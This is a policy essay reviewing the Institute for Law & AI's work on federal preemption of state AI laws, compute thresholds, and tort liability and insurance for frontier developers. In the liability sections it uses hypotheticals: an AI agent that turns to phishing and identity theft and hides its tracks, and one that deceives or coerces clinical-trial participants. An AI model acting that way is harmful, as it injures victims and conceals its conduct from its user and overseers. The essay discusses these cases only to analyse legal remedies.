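LawAI's analysis was timely, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to this result. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025) reported the day before the vote that Senator Maria Cantwell argued all $42.45 billion was at risk and that Cruz denied it. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website described the same clawback power. Neither source establishes that the argument came from LawAI, and lawyers who knew the programme could find it on their own. Weiner, a former chief counsel of the agency that runs BEAD, warned of a stark choice for states in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025). The moratorium also had powerful opponents who didn't need a close reading of its subsections. Forty state attorneys general from both parties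 had objected to it, and Jones Walker quotes South Carolina's Republican attorney general calling it "federal overreach". LawAI probably gave some of these opponents better arguments, but it would be wrong to credit the institute with the 99 votes.

### The executive order

In November 2025 Republicans tried again through the annual defence bill. While they negotiated, a draft executive order with the same aim leaked. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so the draft relied on indirect pressure. A day after the leak, Bullock (2025) analysed the draft in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*.

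The draft would have set up a task force at the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Bullock expected the task force to find "slim pickings". It would rely mainly on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that interfere with trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such laws usually survive unless they deliberately favour local businesses, and SB 53 and RAISE do not. Advocates of preemption therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which also allows challenges to laws whose burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with their local benefits. But the law in *Pike* required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and the court distinguished it from safety legislation. To strike down RAISE under *Pike*, a judge would have to decide that New York's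 legislature was wrong about whether the law makes people safer.

Bullock was wise to answer the *Pike* argument as well, because most of the justices in *Ross* retained that test. He also qualified his prediction, acknowledging that some state might pass a law favouring its own AI companies and that such a law would be vulnerable to challenge.

The task force's other argument would be that existing federal rules already override state AI laws. Bullock doubted this because hardly any such rules exist. The draft sought a national disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission, but the commission regulates telecommunications and information services, and AI systems are neither under existing precedent. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called the attempt quixotic. Bullock added that affected companies could have sued without the task force, and none had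 yet challenged the most notable state laws.

Bullock took the threat to withhold grants more seriously. The draft targeted "non-deployment" BEAD money, the part states don't need for building broadband networks, which he put at more than $21 billion. A federal court in Rhode Island had just ruled against the Transportation Department for a similar tactic, requiring states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's spending clause. States could make all three arguments about BEAD, but Bullock declined to predict who would win. He thought the threat could work anyway, since a lawsuit might hold up the money for years. He expected it to work best on conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations, while California and New York could afford to lose the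 money.

The defence bill passed without preemption, and President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. The signed version kept the threat to broadband money and directed it at states with "onerous" AI laws. Experts again raised legal doubts, but it was unclear whether states would sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). Unlike the leaked draft, the final order told officials not to propose federal legislation overriding state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI. Child safety was one of the subjects that had been in dispute with Blackburn in June.

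Bullock's prediction about grants has held up well so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that by April 2026 some Missouri lawmakers were hesitating over an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million. Missouri is the kind of state he had in mind, and the threat had an effect there without a court ruling. Illinois, a Democratic state, joined California and New York in regulating frontier models. These are only two examples, and Illinois might have legislated under any federal policy.

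Colorado's AI Act, which deals with algorithmic discrimination, was challenged in court in 2026. That weakens Bullock's inference that the absence of lawsuits showed there was little to attack. But the case is a poor test of his prediction about frontier safety laws, because Colorado's law regulates a different problem and was widely criticised as burdensome. The governor who signed it later supported federal preemption to get rid of it. SB 53, the law that matters most for frontier models, was still in force in November 2026.

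### "AI Federalism"

LawAI's authors do not oppose preemption in principle. Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Federalism* that frontier AI is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that the federal government would ideally be its main regulator. He wants Congress to override state laws in narrow categories, one at a time, as it decides what should replace them.

Under Bullock's approach, if Congress required frontier developers to publish safety policies and protected their whistleblowers, it could override the parts of SB 53 that do the same things. It could not use the federal law to justify abolishing state rules on self-driving cars. A broader federal safety regime would justify broader preemption. Congress could also decide that nobody should regulate an activity, provided it did so deliberately and knew which state laws it was removing. Supporters of the moratorium had mostly promised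 to write federal rules later. Bullock objects that overriding state laws first would reduce the pressure on Congress to write any.

Bullock considers a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball a reasonable starting point. It would create a federal transparency regime slightly stronger than the state laws and, in exchange, override state laws for three years in four areas, including algorithmic pricing and discrimination. Bullock thinks Ball defines one of the areas, mental health, too broadly. He also suggests that two years might be better than three, since ChatGPT did not exist three years before he wrote.

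Bullock's evidence is mainly historical. American homes began to use electricity in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, states took over from 1907, and Congress began regulating wholesale trade between states in 1935, after courts had struck down state attempts to do so. States still license electricians. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it overrode state laws on rates, routes and services but not those on airport zoning and lost luggage. Bullock argues that nobody could have drawn these boundaries a few years after the technology appeared, and that every important technology since the railways has followed the same pattern. He cites a Carnegie Endowment study of the same history, which concludes that legislators need not settle the whole division of powers at once. Bullock goes further and holds that any attempt to do so would fail.

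The Internet Tax Freedom Act fits Bullock's pattern less neatly. In 1998, when the commercial web was only a few years old, Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and put no federal tax in their place. Bullock counts the law as good preemption because it was narrow and deliberate. That is fair, but the law also shows that Congress can usefully act early, before states have much experience to learn from. Section 230 of the Communications Act is a harder case for him. Since 1996 it has overridden a wide range of state-law claims against websites over what their users post. Both examples support his preference for preempting a defined subject over banning regulation of a whole technology, but they count against his claim that preemption always came after the federal government had worked out its own approach. The tax ban also shows that temporary preemption can become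 permanent. Congress passed it as a three-year measure, kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. Electricity regulation took about half a century to reach the 1935 settlement. If transformative AI could arrive within ten years, as Winter and Bullock assume, lawmakers have time for very few rounds of trial and correction. Winter and Bullock still oppose broad preemption, and their general argument supplies a reason: a government unsure what rules it needs should avoid closing off the states as a source of them.

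The best case for broad preemption now begins with the same shortage of time. A developer usually sells one model to the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set national policy for people who never voted for its legislature. Bullock concedes that early rules can become entrenched before anyone knows whether they work. His method also requires Congress to return to the subject repeatedly, when it struggles to pass anything. California saw the value of a single rule, since SB 53 overrides local regulation of frontier models by the state's cities and counties.

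This argument depends largely on how much state laws burden developers. Bullock wrote in 2025 that the laws in effect placed no significant burden on them, and SB 53 is a disclosure law with a maximum fine of $1 million. The case for preemption would be stronger if several states adopted conflicting licensing systems. But if Congress is too gridlocked to pass narrow preemption, it may also never pass the framework that is supposed to follow a broad ban. Frontier developers would then have no binding rules of this kind.

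Congress had not replaced the state laws by November 2026. A bill outside the budget process needs 60 votes in the Senate, which required seven Democratic votes when Bullock wrote. Meanwhile, the state laws produce information that a federal law could use and that a moratorium would have cut off. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach behind SB 53, in which companies disclose evidence about risk and public bodies can verify it.

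SB 53 applies Bullock's method on a small scale. Its text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least substantially equivalent. Companies would then avoid reporting twice, and California would keep its own reporting rules until a federal rule of similar strength existed. Under an ordinary preemption law, Congress could replace SB 53 with something weaker. Bullock's principle that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal rule does not prevent this, because a federal rule can cover the same subject as a state law but require much less.

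## Compute thresholds and liability as tools of regulation

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose duties before any harm occurs, so legislators had to decide in advance which developers would have them. Both laws rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. Liability can work without a threshold because it lets people sue once AI has harmed them. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a LawAI primer, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) compare preventing harm with responding to it and recommend neither, though other LawAI authors have stronger views.

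### Compute as a first filter

LawAI describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. Only a few companies make the chips, so governments can keep them from a buyer, which is hardly possible with a published algorithm. Because a chip performs a known number of operations per second, a developer can count the total used in training.

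Winter's main work on the subject is *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), written with Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Lennart Heim. They recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts. A threshold therefore gives a regulator an easy way to choose which models to examine, and spares small developers the paperwork. The regulator can't tell from compute alone whether a model is dangerous or which safeguards it needs, and has to test what the model can do and look at how people use it.

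The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its error. A model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, needs:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

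The result, 9 × 10^25 FLOP, is nine times the EU's threshold and just under California's, so the developer would have the EU's extra duties but none under SB 53. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, its training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

| Law, as adopted or proposed | Compute line | Other tests | Who can change the line |
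|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can designate models below the line, and providers can contest the presumption above it | The Commission |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | The heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 | Training compute worth more than $100 million | A state agency from 2027, for the compute line only |

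One objection to compute thresholds is that training keeps getting more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, which is below SB 53's threshold. A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute on each answer. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither law counts the compute a model uses when it runs.

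SB 1047, the liability bill that Governor Newsom vetoed before he signed SB 53, shows how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. Less than four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek said training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

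That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of chips, so it doesn't mean that anyone can build a frontier model for $6 million. But SB 1047 also counted only the market price of the compute used for training, so V3 would still have fallen below its cost threshold. V3 was below the compute thresholds too. It used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

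Winter and Bullock want regulators to be able to update such definitions. Updates would help with steady gains in efficiency, but a compute threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's V3 would also have covered many weaker models. The Commission's power to designate individual models is better suited to such cases.

Delegation weakens democratic control. Legislators vote on the purpose of the law, but officials whom voters cannot remove then decide which companies must comply. The officials could extend the law to companies that legislators meant to spare, or raise the threshold until the law covers nobody. Delegation also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. Winter, Bullock and others discussed this problem in their 2024 article on defining "frontier model". A legislature can reduce both problems by expressly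 granting officials the power to change the definition and setting limits on that power. California kept the decision with elected politicians, so each change requires a new statute.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Will Automate Compliance* (2026), written by two people who usually disagree about how much to regulate, proposes a different kind of trigger. A rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, a rule on exporting risky models would start when an automated system could identify the models it covers with error rates of no more than 1%, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. They consider this trigger more sensitive to risk than a compute threshold because they assume that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for general ability but doubtful for a specialised biology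 model. Their draft has the Secretary of Commerce decide when the conditions are met, and they concede that a secretary opposed to regulation could delay the decision.

Compute also appears in proposals for international control, such as Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024). Its model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Their leverage would shrink if other countries learned to make advanced chips or manage with fewer of them.

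### Negligence and strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI, has written much of the institute's work on liability. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would notice nothing. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the victims can recover from the developer only if they prove that it failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to prove that. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system caused, however careful the developer was.

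Weil also thinks courts judge care too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip justified the risk or whether a lighter car would have sufficed. He expects them to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making one safe. A developer that only has to match established practices gains no legal advantage by inventing better ones.

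Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer pay in the phishing case. The victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort (a civil wrong) if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on a state of mind, so the bill would let a court presume that the agent had the intention the court would infer if a human had acted similarly, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

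SB 358 is narrower than the strict liability Weil argues for in general. A developer would not be liable for harm done by an agent that behaved as well as the law expects of a human. The bill also reintroduces a question about foreseeability, this time about the user. Weil claims that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state laws because it leaves companies no compliance rules to follow. The foreseeability question weakens that claim, since courts in different states could answer it differently.

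### Liability against regulation

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives liability a larger role than most of its supporters do. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had described liability in Lawfare as one mechanism among others. Weil starts from the premise that developers collect the benefits of frontier AI while other people bear much of the risk. A regulator could correct this with safety rules, but it knows less about the models than the developers do, and a company that has met a rule has little reason to exceed it. If developers have to pay for harm, however, they have a reason to look for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

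He adds that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Strict rules impose their costs immediately, so a legislature must first agree that the risk justifies the cost. Under liability, a company whose products turn out to be safe pays nothing. But disagreement can still be an obstacle, because somebody must persuade a legislature or a court to adopt the stricter liability rule. LawAI returned to the politics in September 2026 with a research article, *AI Governance Under Political Constraints: The Case for Ex Post Liability*.

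Current American law falls well short of what Weil wants. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that victims must prove negligence and that punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, are hard to obtain. Dean Ball points out in *How Should AI Liability Work?* that even in product liability cases, influential guidance for judges has since 1998 applied a test close to negligence to faulty designs. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) nonetheless describes lawsuits as one of victims' main routes to redress in the near term, because federal legislation on AI is moving slowly.

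These gaps became more important in October 2026. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts doubted American law covered rogue agents. Later that month, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

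LawAI has also published a less drastic proposal, which would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that because developers chose to build opaque systems, courts should relax the foreseeability requirement in the victim's favour. This would make it harder for a developer to escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the strange way its agent caused an injury. Judges could adopt this more easily than strict liability, but the phishing victims would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

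European liability law also has a gap. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after the year's incidents. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

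### Harms too large to pay for

No court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or disables the legal system. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

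The punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages will satisfy the Constitution. Weil acknowledges that courts resist high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. Legislators could remove the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

The $2 billion is also too small unless such an accident is certain. Suppose only one in ten deployments with the same hidden risk produces a smaller accident and a lawsuit. A developer would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. As warnings become rarer, the necessary award grows until the developer can't pay that either. Weil accepts that his method fails when warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason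 to expect that.

The jury would need to estimate the probability that experts dispute, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury would at least know how one system had failed, which would help it judge that system's faults but would give it little evidence on whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%.

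### Causation and innovation

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that some harms are too indirect for a lawsuit. If one company publishes technical details that help its rivals catch up, and a third company then rushes out an unsafe model, no court would hold the first company responsible. A claim over election interference is also unlikely to succeed. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Officials care more about politics than about damages, so for government use of AI he looks to ideas such as law-following AI.

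His main argument assumes that victims can usually trace a harm to a particular AI system. But in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a post that LawAI published without endorsing its views, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that if a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write the attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If so, nobody will sue the developer under either negligence or strict liability.

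Weil responds to the complaint that strict liability discourages innovation by arguing that it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This is true if the developer collects all the benefits. Suppose a system would bring society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer earns $20 million, and would cause $30 million of harm. Society would gain overall, but the developer, liable for the harm, would lose $10 million and abandon the project. Weil recognises this problem and prefers to solve it by subsidising useful projects, because letting developers avoid paying for harm rewards dangerous projects as well as useful ones. He also expects that developers can often reduce the harm without giving up much of the benefit, in which case liability would lead them to build the system more safely.

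### Insurance

A developer that underestimates its own risks, or expects to go bankrupt before it pays for any harm, has too little reason to take care. Weil's remedy is compulsory liability insurance, which would make the developer pay for risk from the day it deployed a system. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, some of whom worked for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, combined this insurance with strict liability for some harms and wider punitive damages in an earlier report, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024). *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Weil and Arnold 2025), a set of comments giving their own views and not LawAI's, warned that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability, because a company that will never have to pay has nothing to insure against.

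The main alternative to this plan is regulation by licensed private bodies, which Ball and Hadfield favour. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such bodies. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would choose and pay their own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies competed by offering lenient ratings. Insurers, by contrast, have to pay the claims when they underestimate a risk, and Weil argues that this is why car insurers fund honest crash ratings.

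Schwarcz and Wolff draw the opposite lesson from insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers had little data because most victims had no duty to report attacks. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Partly because customers disliked closer inspection, insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. They also set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies with better security got little or no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult for insurers and prefer reporting laws like SB 53, which would produce the missing data.

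Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic, predicting that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance has grown into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But a market can grow without making its customers safer, as Weil's plan requires it to do. The AI insurance market is at an earlier stage. Trout (2026), who now works for a company in that market, reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks while start-ups are beginning to cover them.

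Weil partly answers the cyber example. He says bearing the risk is not enough, and that customers must also share the losses and insurers must hold adequate capital. There are also few frontier developers, so an insurer could examine each one closely. But it would have few past losses to learn from, and one disaster could cost more than all the premiums it had collected.

Weil no longer relies on insurers for the largest disasters, because an insurer that such a disaster would bankrupt has no more reason than an auditor to price the risk correctly. He suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. He also suggests a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance. The terrorism backstop limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the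 $16 trillion he gives as the cost of COVID-19 to the United States, but he notes that Congress could set a higher limit.

The taxpayer-funded backstop would move some of the largest risks from AI developers to the public, which is in tension with his earlier view. In 2024 he rejected Price-Anderson as a model because it moves such risks from companies to the public, and he wanted AI developers to bear them or insure them privately.

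A law requiring insurance would also have to define who must buy it. Weil would scale the requirement with a model's dangerous capabilities, and lists training compute among the facts an insurer could use to set the premium. Capabilities are harder to measure than compute, especially before training ends, so a legislature would probably still begin with a compute threshold.
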